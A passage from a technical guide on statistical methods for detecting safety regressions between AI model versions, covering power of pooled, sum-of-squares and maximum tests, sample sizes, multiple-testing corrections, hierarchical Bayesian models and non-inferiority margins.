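Researchers usually compare tests by simulation. They generate many data sets in which nothing has changed, run each test on all of them, and count the false alarms. If a test's actual false alarm rate (its size) is not 5%, they can replace its threshold with the value that the test statistic exceeds in 5% of the unchanged data sets, then measure size-corrected power with the new threshold. Lopes and colleagues instead used ROC curves, which plot power against the actual false alarm rate for every possible threshold, so a test doesn't look better just because its threshold is too low. They also used calibration curves, which plot the actual false alarm rate against the stated one.

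A simulated rejection rate r from R runs has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/R). With 1,000 runs, this is 0.7 percentage points at a rate of 5% and 1.6 points at a rate of 50%. A measured size between 3.6% and 6.4% is compatible with a true size of 5%, and a two-point difference in power between tests may be due to chance.

The comparison also depends on what researchers hold constant as they spread a change over more categories. Many studies fix the sum of the squared changes, but a developer is more likely to think of a fixed total loss, such as 40 items out of 2,000. The table gives the power of three tests under both conventions, for 200 independent categories with normally distributed scores. In the first three columns of results, the changes are measured in standard deviations and their squares add up to 50. In the last three, the losses add up to 40 standard deviations, as in the invented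 benchmark.

| Affected categories | Squares fixed: pooled | Squares fixed: sum of squares | Squares fixed: maximum | Loss fixed: pooled | Loss fixed: sum of squares | Loss fixed: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

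These are normal approximations, and all the changes are losses. With the squares fixed, the sum-of-squares test looks dependable because its power never changes. With the total loss fixed, its power collapses as the loss spreads. The pooled test is the best of the three under either convention once 50 categories are affected, and the worst or nearly the worst when only five are. (Five losses of 8 standard deviations each could not occur with ten items per category, where the largest possible standardised loss is 3.16.)

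### Simulations with large tasks

Kübler and colleagues ran the published simulation that is closest to a safety evaluation, because it uses flips. They simulated 1 to 20 tasks with 500 to 10,000 items each and a flip rate of 10%, and ran each configuration 1,000 times. In one scenario, 52% of the flips in every task were for the worse, a loss of 0.4 points. In another, 58% were for the worse in a single task, a loss of 1.6 points, and the other tasks did not change. The pooled test did best when all the tasks got worse, and the max-drop test did best when only one did. Fisher's method was in between in both scenarios.

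Kübler and colleagues show the rejection rates only as curves. A normal approximation for 20 tasks, averaged over the possible task sizes, gives a rough idea of the gap:

| Test | All 20 tasks lose 0.4 points | One task of 20 loses 1.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Max-drop | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The total signal varies in this design. Each extra task adds evidence of the loss if every task gets worse, but only noise if just one does. The tasks also have far more flips than the categories in the invented benchmark, so the max-drop test would do much worse on that benchmark than these figures suggest.

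Kübler and colleagues compared their tests on real models with two rules of thumb from Dutta and colleagues. One rule flags a model if its accuracy drops by more than 2 points, and the other if at least 5% of items flip. A version of the larger Llama with 8-bit weights and activations lost 0.61 points, with 4.2% of items flipping. Neither rule flagged it, although the pooled p-value was 0.00001. Three versions of the smaller Llama exceeded the 5% flip limit, although their accuracy changed by no more than 0.05 points and none of their p-values was below 0.2. The true changes in these models are unknown, so these results don't measure power, but they do show that a fixed limit is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. In the invented benchmark, the 2-point rule would miss the 2-point loss half the time.

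### Simulations that vary the number of changes

Feng, Jiang and colleagues compared sum-of-squares, maximum and combined tests on 100 observations of 200 variables. They spread effects with a fixed sum of squares across 1 to 20 variables. As the number of affected variables grew, the maximum test lost power and the sum-of-squares test gained slightly. The combined test, which uses the smaller of the two p-values, had power close to that of the better test throughout.

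They also reported that higher criticism and the power enhancement method did worse than the combined test throughout. This part of the comparison is unfair because the thresholds for both methods were too strict, and both would have detected more with correct ones. With 100 observations of 200 variables, the actual size of the higher criticism test was between 0.5% and 3.8%, and that of power enhancement between 0.3% and 2.5%, depending on the distribution and the correlations.

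Ma and colleagues later tested the same two methods with size correction, at a similar total signal. Higher criticism then had about the same power as their own combined test when many variables had changed, and power enhancement had about the same power as the combined test when very few had. The size correction probably explains part of the improvement, but the comparisons also differed in other ways.

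The study's main purpose was to find how many of the largest squared changes a test should add up. When fewer than ten variables had changed, the best number was the true number of changed variables. Adding up too many noticeably reduced power, while adding up somewhat too few still worked reasonably well. When more variables had changed, the exact number mattered little as long as it was fairly large. Summing the five largest squared changes worked better than summing the largest quarter or half if fewer than ten variables had changed, and worse if many had. Merging several such sums with the Cauchy combination gave good power whether few or many variables had changed. These results are for continuous data with 100 or 200 observations, and every test in the study ignored the direction of the changes.

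Smaller samples cause more trouble with size. Ghosh, Ayyala and Hellebuyck (2020), in *Two-Sample High Dimensional Mean Test Based On Prepivots*, compared two groups of 35 observations each, with 2,000 runs per setting. Their own maximum test adjusts each variable's t-statistic for skewness and heavy tails before taking the largest. These are results for 200 normally distributed variables with correlations that fade slowly along the list:

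| Test | Alarms with no change | One variable differs by 0.9 standard deviations | Six variables differ by up to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted maximum | 4.5% | 48% | 38% |
| Cai, Liu and Xia's maximum | 8.5% | 57% | 51% |
| Chen and Qin's sum of squares | 5.7% | 22% | 71% |
| Srivastava and Du's rescaled squares | 5.1% | 19% | 67% |

The maximum tests have the most power when one variable is affected, and the sums of squares do when six are. Cai, Liu and Xia's test appears more powerful than the adjusted maximum in both cases, but it also raises almost twice as many false alarms. Its false alarm rate rose with the number of variables and reached 13% to 14% with 3,000 normally distributed variables, while the adjusted maximum stayed close to 5%. The total signal again varied between settings, so the columns show which test is better for each pattern but not how much spreading the same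 signal over more variables affects power.

Real data can stand in for a simulation if it is fairly clear what the answer should be. Feng, Jiang and colleagues took monthly returns for 374 stocks from 2005 to 2018, most of which had earned more on average than a risk-free investment. They drew random samples of months and recorded how often each test rejected the hypothesis of no extra return:

| Months sampled | Maximum | Sum of squares | Combined |
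|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35% | 39% | 40% |
| 50 | 40% | 51% | 51% |
| 70 | 44% | 67% | 62% |
| 100 | 52% | 86% | 83% |

The combined test had at most five points less power than the sum of squares, a small loss for a test that is better at detecting sparse changes. These figures are less reliable than 1,000 repetitions would normally make them, because all the samples came from the same 167 months and overlapped heavily. The same paper also gives a sparse example, testing whether spending on any of 164 search keywords was related to a shop's daily sales. The maximum test gave a p-value of 0.006, the combined test 0.01 and the sum of squares 0.14.

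### How far these studies are from ten yes-or-no items

The simulations with many variables use continuous scores and at least 35 observations per group, which is typical of the field. *An overview of tests on high-dimensional means* (Huang, Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on comparing the average vectors of two groups, which corresponds to the repeated-suite design. It also describes Läuter's exact tests for samples smaller than the number of variables, but even these assume normally distributed data.

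*Testing homogeneity of proportions from sparse binomial data with a large number of groups* (2017) tests whether many groups of yes-or-no data share the same rate. Applied to flips, the test would check whether the share of downward flips is the same in every category. It would have no power to detect a loss spread evenly over all categories, because the share would still be the same in each. It could, however, show whether a known loss is concentrated in some categories.

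The simulations in that paper still show that standard tests can perform poorly with small counts. In one setting, the ordinary chi-squared test flagged a difference in 7.3% of runs when all the groups had the same rate, but in only 2.6% when the rates differed slightly. One of the new tests flagged 4.7% of runs when the rates were the same and 12.3% when they differed slightly. In one case with larger differences, the new test flagged 49% of runs and the chi-squared test flagged 6%.

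*Testing the homogeneity of risk differences with sparse count data* (2018) is closer in one respect, because it tests whether the difference between two rates varies across groups. But its counts are small because events are rare within groups that have many observations, whereas a category with ten items has few observations. None of these simulations covers 200 categories with ten yes-or-no items each, so the power of the tests in that setting must be calculated directly.

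### Dividing 2,000 items into categories

Suppose a developer has 2,000 items and must decide how many categories to divide them into. If 10% of items flip and the safety rate falls by 2 percentage points in every category, the expected totals are 120 downward and 80 upward flips. These totals don't depend on the number of categories, so neither does the power of the pooled test. The sum-of-squares test loses power as the categories get smaller, because it relies on pairs of flips within a category and these become rarer.

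| Categories × items | Flips per category | Pairs of flips within categories | Power, pooled | Power, sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 100 | 10 | 990 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 50 × 40 | 4 | 390 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 100 × 20 | 2 | 190 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 200 × 10 | 1 | 90 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 × 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

The maximum test also prefers large categories. By the same normal approximation, its power is 0.26 with 20 categories and 0.10 with 200.

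A developer who only wants to detect a general loss can use as many categories as the subject requires, and so cover more kinds of harm. A developer who also wants to find where a loss occurred, or to detect changes that cancel out, needs more items in each category.

Merging small categories helps only if they changed in the same direction. In the earlier example, 100 categories lost 10 points and 100 gained 10, with 20% of items flipping, and the sum-of-squares test had a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.7. Merging the categories in pairs would raise the ratio to 6.9 if both members of each pair changed in the same direction, but random pairing would lower it to about 3.4, because half of the pairs would combine a loss with a gain. The developer has to choose the pairs by subject before seeing the results, since choosing them by their scores would invalidate the test.

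### Sample size for the pooled test

Setting the power formula to the desired value and solving for the number of items gives

N = f × (z₁ + z₂)² / δ²,

where f is the flip rate, δ the loss to detect, z₁ the normal threshold for the false alarm rate and z₂ the one for the power. For a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 90%, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 1.282, so N is about 8.57 × f / δ². These are the numbers of items required:

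| Loss to detect | 5% of items flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 17,100 | 34,300 | 68,500 |
| 1 point | 4,280 | 8,570 | 17,100 |
| 2 points | 1,070 | 2,140 | 4,280 |
| 4 points | 270 | 540 | 1,070 |

Detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many items, while halving the flip rate halves the number needed. The exact test needs up to about 10% more items because its actual false positive rate is slightly below 5%. If items share templates, the developer has to multiply N by the design effect.

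Kübler and colleagues ask how many items are needed for a 95% chance of detecting a 0.2-point drop. At the 4.2% flip rate they observed for the larger Llama with an 8-bit cache, the formula gives about 113,000 items. Their benchmark suite had 20,282 items for that model, enough to detect a true loss of 0.3 points only about two thirds of the time.

The flip rate is often unknown before the evaluation, but a developer can estimate it by running a first batch of items and counting the flips without looking at their directions. If 200 of the first 1,000 items flip, the estimated flip rate is 20%, and detecting a 2-point loss will take about 4,280 items in total. Choosing the sample size this way doesn't affect the false alarm rate, because the coin-toss test uses only the directions of the flips, which the developer hasn't seen at that point.

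Other tests need far more items for the same job. The next table gives the numbers for a 90% chance of detecting the 2-point loss across 200 categories, with 10% of items flipping:

| Aim | Items per category | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from the pooled test | 11 | 2,200 |
| Alarm from the sum-of-squares test | 74 | 14,800 |
| At least one category significant after Bonferroni | 364 | 72,800 |
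| A particular category significant after Bonferroni | 5,670 | 1,134,000 |

Developers can therefore detect that a small loss exists with a modest number of items, but most can't test enough items to prove it in each category.

### Items that never flip

Adding items on which both models always get the same score does not make a regression easier to detect. Suppose a developer adds 2,000 such items to the invented benchmark, which doubles the cost of running it. The average loss falls from 2 points to 1 and the flip rate from 10% to 5%, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.01 × √(4,000 / 0.05), which is still 2.83.

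Kübler and colleagues removed such items from MMLU-Pro, using the ten trial runs described earlier. They had set the randomness of the answers so that about 20% of the scores would flip in each run. When they then compared real versions of the model, the share of questions that flipped rose from 20.5% to 31.1% for the version with 4-bit weights, and from 15.5% to 24.4% for the one with an 8-bit cache. The price was the loss of 14% and 11% of the flips. (The counts in the paper do not quite add up. Removing 5,604 of the 12,032 questions should leave 6,428, but the comparisons use 6,807.)

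If the flips lost to the filter split between up and down like the others, a test with a power of 0.88 on the full set would have about 0.84 on the reduced one, a small loss for over 40% fewer answers. But the filter relies on ten trial runs of the full benchmark, which require about 120,000 answers, and it saves about 5,200 for each version tested. Unless the trial runs already exist, the filter reduces the total number of answers only after about 23 versions.

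In a safety suite, items that the old model always passes can flip only downward, so filtering them out removes losses from the count but no gains. If the old model is safe on 90% of items, most of the items that never flip in trial runs will be ones it always passes. Suppose these items account for 30 of the 120 downward flips in the invented benchmark and none of the 80 upward flips. Filtering them out leaves the pooled test with 90 downward flips and 80 upward flips, which raises its p-value from 0.003 to about 0.25.

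Reusing the trial runs can hide losses too. Suppose an unchanged model gives an unsafe answer 5% of the time on each item. The filter keeps only items with at least one unsafe answer in the ten runs, or about 40% of them. On these items, 12.5% of the recorded answers are unsafe, but in a new run only about 5% will be. A developer who used one of the ten runs as the old model's score would therefore see a false improvement of 7.5 points. Kübler and colleagues avoided this by comparing against a separate run. A developer who filters a safety suite also needs new answers from the old model, and should still run the full suite on any version intended for release.

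### Choosing a test for the expected pattern

The choice of test depends on which pattern of change the developer most wants to detect and on how the data are laid out. Unless otherwise noted, the entries in the table are for separate items scored as safe or unsafe.

| Expected pattern or data | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss in most categories | Pooled test | Gains cancel losses |
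| Small loss in most categories, with items that share templates | Sign-flip test that reverses whole clusters | Needs many clusters |
| Large losses in some categories, large gains in others | Squares of losses only, with a coin-toss threshold | Gains still offset part of the losses |
| Large changes in either direction | Sum-of-squares test | Also raises an alarm for improvements |
| Severe loss in one category | Maximum test with a coin-toss threshold, or Tarone's correction | Needs several flips in that category |
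| Clear losses in about 4 to 14 of 200 categories | Higher criticism or a sum of the largest squared losses, with a coin-toss threshold | Weak against a small shared loss |
| Unknown, but probably a shared loss | Pooled test at 4% and a test for sparse losses at 1% | Slightly less power than the pooled test alone |
| Repeated-suite data, shared loss | Sum of all scores, reversing the signs of whole repetitions | Few repetitions limit the p-value |
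| Published category scores only | Sign-flip test on the category changes | The number of categories limits the p-value |

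## What may be concluded from an alarm, or from its absence?

An alarm from the pooled test is evidence that the new model became less safe on average over the kinds of prompts in the benchmark. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how often updates reduce safety. Suppose one update in five lowers safety by 2 percentage points and the others change nothing. On the invented benchmark, where the pooled test has a power of 0.88 and a false alarm rate of 5%, about 81% of alarms would be real. If only one update in fifty lowered safety by that much, 26% would be real.

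When the test raises an alarm, the observed loss also tends to be larger than the true loss. With 200 flips among 2,000 items, the test raises an alarm only if at least 113 are downward, a net loss of at least 1.3 points. If the true loss is half a point, every alarm overstates it by a factor of at least 2.6.

The alarm also gives no indication of which categories got worse, which is usually the next thing a developer wants to know.

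### Controlling the share of false discoveries

One option is to return to the separate categories and apply a milder correction than Bonferroni's. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and flags every category up to the last one whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i/p, where i is the category's rank and p is the number of categories.

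This threshold becomes more lenient as more categories show strong evidence, but ten items can rarely provide such evidence. A category with ten downward flips out of ten is flagged only if at least four of the 200 categories have that result. One with six downward flips and no upward ones is flagged only if at least 63 categories do as badly. In the invented benchmark, the worst categories typically have three downward flips and no upward ones. That gives a p-value of 1/8, which is too high to be flagged because the procedure never flags a p-value above 0.05.

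The false discovery rate also applies only to the complete list of flagged categories. Goeman and Solari (2011) point out in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* that the rate among items picked from the list can exceed the stated level. If a procedure flags 40 categories and two are false alarms, the five most surprising categories may well include both false alarms, and a developer might investigate only those five.

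### Counting worse categories without naming them

Goeman and Solari let the analyst choose any set of categories, even after seeing the data, and calculate how many of them must have changed. They use closed testing, a method from 1976, which works as follows for safety losses:

1. For every possible group of categories, test at the 5% level whether none of them got worse.
2. Reject that hypothesis for a group only if the tests also reject it for every larger group containing that group.
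3. In the chosen set, find the largest group for which the hypothesis survives. At most that many categories escaped a loss, so all the others in the set must have got worse.

The bounds hold with 95% confidence for every set at once. One of the groups contains exactly the categories that did not get worse, and its test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. When it doesn't, step 2 prevents false rejections of any smaller group within it, so all the bounds are correct.

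Goeman and Solari give an example with four p-values, which could belong to four safety categories: 0.051 for A, 0.064 for B, 0.097 for C and 0.108 for D. They test each group with Fisher's method.

| Group | Total of −2 ln(p) | Threshold | Hypothesis of no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20.6 | 15.5 | Rejected |
| B, C, D | 14.6 | 12.6 | Rejected |
| B, D | 9.9 | 9.5 | Rejected |
| C, D | 9.1 | 9.5 | Survives |
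| A | 5.95 | 5.99 | Survives |

The other groups of three and the other pairs have larger totals than those shown, so the tests reject them too. The largest group the tests do not reject is C and D, so at least two of the four categories got worse. The tests reject every pair among A, B and C, so at least two of those three got worse. Yet no single category is significant, even without a correction.

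Goeman and Solari's second example has p-values for 16 side effects of a drug, and the smallest p-value is 0.02. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags none of the side effects. Closed testing shows that at least five of them are real. It also shows that at least one of three stomach and bowel problems is real, even if an analyst picks out that group after seeing the data. Goeman and Solari assume that the side effects are independent, which they admit is open to dispute.

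The same method works on the invented benchmark, with the pooled test in step 1. With 120 downward and 80 upward flips, a typical data set has about three categories with three downward flips and no upward ones, and about 14 with two downward flips and no upward ones. The result is still significant after removing the six categories with the largest net losses. Removing a seventh leaves 103 downward and 80 upward flips, for a p-value of 0.052, which is no longer significant. The developer can therefore conclude that at least seven categories got worse, although all 200 actually did.

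Two hundred categories form far too many groups to test one by one, but a sum test only requires checking the least favourable group of each size, which is easy to find by sorting the categories. The choice of test also depends on the aim. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) notes that Bonferroni and maximum tests are often the weakest for a whole group but tend to be better for naming individual categories.

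An analyst may also want to count the categories that improved. *Simultaneous directional inference* (Heller and Solari, 2023) gives simultaneous lower bounds on the numbers of gains and losses, which could show that a change was mixed and not just small. The method adjusts for choosing each direction from the data. This adjustment requires that, when nothing has changed, at most half of the p-values below 1/2 are 1/4 or less. A category with two flips violates this condition, because its only possible p-value below 1/2 is 1/4. The method is therefore safer for categories with many flips or for averages over many answers.

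### Testing down a tree

Testing families of harms can locate a loss more precisely than a count can. Suppose the developer sorts the 200 categories into ten families of 20, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, before seeing the results. The first test covers the whole benchmark at the 5% level. If it raises an alarm, the developer tests each family at 0.5%, and then tests the categories within any significant family at 0.025%.

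This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%. The first false alarm on any branch must occur at the highest group that contains no real loss. These groups do not overlap, so their shares of the 5% add up to at most 5%.

Suppose the 120 downward and 80 upward flips include 30 downward and 10 upward flips in the weapons family, a loss of 10 points on its 200 items. The p-value is 0.003 for the whole benchmark and 0.001 for the family, so the developer can identify the weapons family as having regressed. But the threshold for a category is 0.00025, the same as with Bonferroni, and a category of ten items still cannot produce a p-value that low. If the loss is instead the same in every family, a typical family has 12 downward and 8 upward flips and a p-value of 0.25, so the developer can detect a regression only in the benchmark as a whole.

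A pooled test at the top can also end the search too early. If gains in other families cancel the loss on weapons, the developer never tests the weapons family. A test that squares only the losses is less vulnerable to this cancellation.

Other methods use groups to control the false discovery rate. Carragher's *Methods for Detecting Safety Signals in Clinical Trials Using Body-Systems* describes several for drug trials, where the groups are body systems. Most of them keep the false discovery rate at or below the stated level if the test statistics are independent or have certain positive correlations. The group version of Benjamini–Hochberg does so only in large samples.

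### Estimating all the categories together

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the size of every category's change at once. It treats the categories as related, so a category with little data gets an estimate close to the average of the others.

Berry and Berry (2004), in *Accounting for multiplicities in assessing drug safety*, developed such a model for side effects. Let X be the number of patients with a given side effect among the N₀ who took a placebo, and Y the number among the N₁ who took the drug. The model is

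- X ~ Binomial(N₀, c) and Y ~ Binomial(N₁, t)
- logit(c) = γ and logit(t) = γ + θ
- θ = 0 with probability π, and otherwise θ ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

Here logit(c) is the log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), and θ is the drug's effect. Each body system, such as the heart and blood vessels, has its own π, μ and σ², which come from distributions shared by all the systems. Evidence about one side effect therefore strongly influences the estimates for others in the same system, and weakly influences those in other systems.

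Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, brought this approach to AI evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. For yes-or-no scores their basic equation is

Yⱼ ~ Binomial(1, sⱼ), with logit(sⱼ) = β₀ + β₁X₁ⱼ + … + βₖXₖⱼ,

where sⱼ is the probability of success on item j and the Xs record features such as the model and the category. The hierarchical version gives the category effects a common distribution.

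A version for paired safety scores is simple. Suppose the old model's log-odds of a safe answer to an item are a, and the new model's are a − θᵢ, where θᵢ is the loss in category i. The difficulty a cancels when we look only at items that flip, which leaves

- bᵢ ~ Binomial(mᵢ, qᵢ), with logit(qᵢ) = θᵢ
- θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

where bᵢ of the mᵢ flips in category i go down. The analyst also chooses prior distributions for μ, the average loss, and τ, the spread between categories. The result is a posterior distribution, meaning the probabilities of different losses given both the prior and the data.

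This lets a developer calculate the probability that a loss matters in practice. With 120 downward and 80 upward flips, and a prior that gives nearly equal weight to every average loss, the probability that the average loss exceeds 1 point is about 92%. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) uses the same approach to calculate the probability that two classifiers are practically equivalent across many data sets.

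### How much the prior matters

The spread between categories determines how far the model pulls each estimate towards the average. In the invented benchmark, a category's observed change has a standard error of about 10 points. If the true losses have an average of 2 points and a standard deviation of 2 points, a category's own data get a weight of

2² / (2² + 10²) = 0.04.

A category with three downward flips and no upward ones has an observed loss of 30 points, but its estimated loss is about 3 points. If the spread is 5 points instead, the weight is 0.2 and the estimated loss is 7.6 points.

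The data can barely distinguish between these two cases. Estimating the spread, like the sum-of-squares test, relies on pairs of flips within categories, and 90 pairs are too few to reliably reveal a spread of less than about 4 points. The prior for τ therefore strongly affects the estimates for single categories, but affects the average much less.

The model also assumes that nothing known in advance sets one category apart. If the true loss in one category is 60 points and the spread is 2 points, the estimate for that category is about 4 points. In a safety evaluation, that outlier may be the failure the developer needs to find. A prior that allows a few extreme changes would reduce this problem. Shrinking extreme estimates is often desirable, though, and Xia, Ma and Carlin, in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals in clinical trials*, value the method partly because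 it moderates extreme results that are probably due to chance.

A simulation by Carragher (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals*, suggests that such a model does need a correction for multiple comparisons, although Luettgau and colleagues write that it needs none because it estimates all the parameters together. The simulation covered 45 side effects in eight body systems, with 450 patients in each group and 500 repetitions. The drug raised the rates of nine side effects, so there were 4,500 chances to find a real effect and 18,000 to flag a false one. The Bayesian methods flagged an effect when its posterior probability reached 95%.

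| Method | Real effects found | False effects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97% | 682 |
| Bonferroni | 72% | 12 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 89% | 114 |
| Group Benjamini–Hochberg | 99% | 144 |
| Berry and Berry's model | 96% | 9 |
| The same model, without the option θ = 0 | 99.8% | 582 |

The hierarchical model flagged almost as many false effects as uncorrected tests did when it had no separate probability that an effect is exactly zero. Including that probability removed nearly all of them, but it also made the model miss some real effects. Assuming that some effects are exactly zero would be a poor choice for a developer who expects a small loss everywhere. The simulation also favours methods that use groups, because seven of the nine real effects made up one entire body system. Carragher calls the 95% cut-off arbitrary and reports smaller differences between the methods when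 side effects are independent.

The evidence from AI evaluations is more modest. UK AISI's *HiBayES* page reports that when the institute compared two language models across several subjects, a hierarchical model gave differences similar to those from t-tests but described their uncertainty in more detail. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical estimates of one effect were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters. That stability is useful, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable when they are wrong.

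An analyst can check some of these assumptions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology, used cross-validation to choose between statistical models that did and did not share information across five tasks. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that repeated evaluations often vary more than a binomial model predicts. They add a parameter for the extra variation because the posterior would otherwise be too narrow.

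### Why the absence of an alarm proves little

The pooled test on the invented benchmark misses a true loss of 1 point about 59% of the time. A developer who wants to claim that safety was maintained therefore needs a non-inferiority test, which treats an unacceptable loss as the null hypothesis.

The developer first chooses a margin, the smallest loss that would be unacceptable. The null hypothesis is that the true loss is at least that large. The test rejects it if the one-sided 95% upper limit for the loss is below the margin.

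Suppose 2,000 items produce 105 downward and 95 upward flips, a net loss of 0.5 points with 10% of items flipping. The standard error is √(0.1 / 2,000), or 0.71 points, so the upper limit is

0.5 + 1.645 × 0.71 = 1.7 points.

The new model is non-inferior with a margin of 2 points but not with a margin of 1 point. The pooled test gives a p-value of about 0.26, so it raises no alarm, but that alone would not have ruled out a loss of 2 points. The same observed loss can lead to quite different conclusions with other numbers of items:

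| Items | Observed loss | Alarm from pooled test | Upper limit | Non-inferior with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 points | No | 4.2 points | No |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | No | 1.7 points | Yes |
| 20,000 | 0.5 points | Yes | 0.9 points | Yes |

With 20,000 items, the loss is both statistically significant and smaller than the margin. These results are compatible because the pooled test checks whether the loss is greater than zero, while the non-inferiority test checks whether it is less than 2 points.

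If safety has not changed, the test needs about 2,140 items for a 90% chance of passing the model with a 2-point margin, the same number it needs for a 90% chance of detecting a 2-point loss. If the model has lost 1 point, the same chance of passing requires about 8,570 items, because the true loss is only 1 point below the margin.

Proving non-inferiority in every category is far more demanding. It requires no Bonferroni correction, because the developer makes the claim only if all the categories pass. But each category needs about 6,000 items, or 1.2 million in total, for an unchanged model to have a 90% chance of passing in all 200.

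Overlapping intervals are not a substitute for this test. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that two quantities are equivalent if the interval for one lies fully within that for the other. But wide intervals can meet this criterion simply because there are few data, and ten items per category give very wide intervals.

### The margin in a study of speculative decoding

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) uses a two-sided version of this test. To save time, speculative decoding has a small draft model propose text and a larger model check it. Kadadekar studied whether an unsafe draft model could make the final answers less safe when the models do not choose their words at random. Kadadekar required the change in each safety score to be significantly less than 3 points in either direction.

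Kadadekar gives no reason based on harm for choosing a 3-point limit. One model refused 97% of a set of harmful requests, so a 3-point drop there would double its share of unsafe answers from 3% to 6%. The study also limits a second measure of change, Cohen's h, to 0.1. Kadadekar set this limit after seeing the results and acknowledges that this was circular, although a check on held-out comparisons gave nearly the same limit.

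The study was also too small to test for a 3-point margin. Kadadekar puts the smallest change it could reliably detect at 7.4 to 8.3 points for each pair of models. Yet one jailbreak score passed the 3-point test after changing by 2.7 points, from 0.408 to 0.435. An ordinary test at the 5% level would pass that score only if the standard error were below 0.2 points. Even if every flip went in the same direction, that would take about 7,900 items. The whole rerun for that pair of models produced 4,006 answers, only some of them to jailbreak prompts.

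Exact text comparisons provide better evidence. Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers, and the final answers were byte-for-byte identical to those with the normal draft model in all 4,006 cases. This supports the conclusion for that setup without any margin.

### When a small average loss matters

A margin for the average loss counts all unsafe answers as equally harmful unless the developer weights them by severity. Suppose ten of the 200 categories cover grave harms, such as help with biological weapons, and each of their items gets a weight of 20. If only those ten categories get worse, by 5 points each, the weighted test has a power of about 0.46 and the unweighted test about 0.10. But weighting lowers the power to detect a 2-point loss across all categories from 0.88 to 0.33. These figures are normal approximations that assume 10% of items flip in every category.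 A developer who cares about both kinds of loss could split the 5% significance level between the two tests.

Weights are not enough for a harm that is unacceptable even once in a thousand answers. If a model answers all ten prompts in a category safely, the 95% upper limit for its rate of unsafe answers is still 26%. Getting the limit below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers, all of them safe. A developer should therefore read every downward flip in such a category, whatever the p-value, because a single answer with usable instructions for making a weapon is a serious finding.

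Conversely, some significant losses come from the grading rather than from any change in the model. The developer may have changed the grader or the safety policy between versions, or the grader may apply the policy wrongly, as with the translation requests in the GPT-5.5 card. Rescoring the old model's stored answers can separate these effects. Suppose the old model scored 90% under the old grader and the new model scores 88% under the new one. If the old answers also score 88% under the new grader, the whole fall comes from the change of grader. A new policy also requires judgement, because the developer may now want an answer that breaks the old rules.

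*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on the raw scores of a language model grader. It supports corrections that use a smaller set of human grades to estimate the grader's average error. This correction adds uncertainty, which the upper limit in a non-inferiority test should include.

### Tests on the text of the answers

Some tests compare the answers themselves instead of their safety scores. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) collect several answers to the same prompt before and after a change. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar pairs of answers are. If the change had no effect, answers from before and after should resemble each other as much as the earlier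 answers resemble one another. The p-value comes from a permutation test, which shuffles the answers between the two sets.

This test can detect changes that a safety score misses, such as a change in the tone of a model's medical advice. It can also raise an alarm when the new model only words its refusals more politely. Rauba and colleagues note that a significant result means a detectable shift in meaning, but a non-significant result does not show that the answers have the same distribution.

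Results from Rauba and colleagues illustrate the second point. When they compared eight models with GPT-4, only two differed significantly, and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, was not one of them. In another experiment, they changed medical details that should have altered a model's recommendation. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test detected between 2% and 23% of these changes, depending on the model. These rates may be low partly because some models overlooked the new details, so the rates do not measure the test's power alone.

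Text comparisons are most useful when nothing is supposed to change, for example when a developer moves the same model to new hardware. In one such case in Kadadekar's study, a switch to a different number format left only 36% to 53% of the answers identical, depending on the model, but no safety score in the comparison moved by more than 2.7 points. A new model version is supposed to answer differently, so a text test with enough data will almost always raise an alarm, whether the model has become more or less safe.
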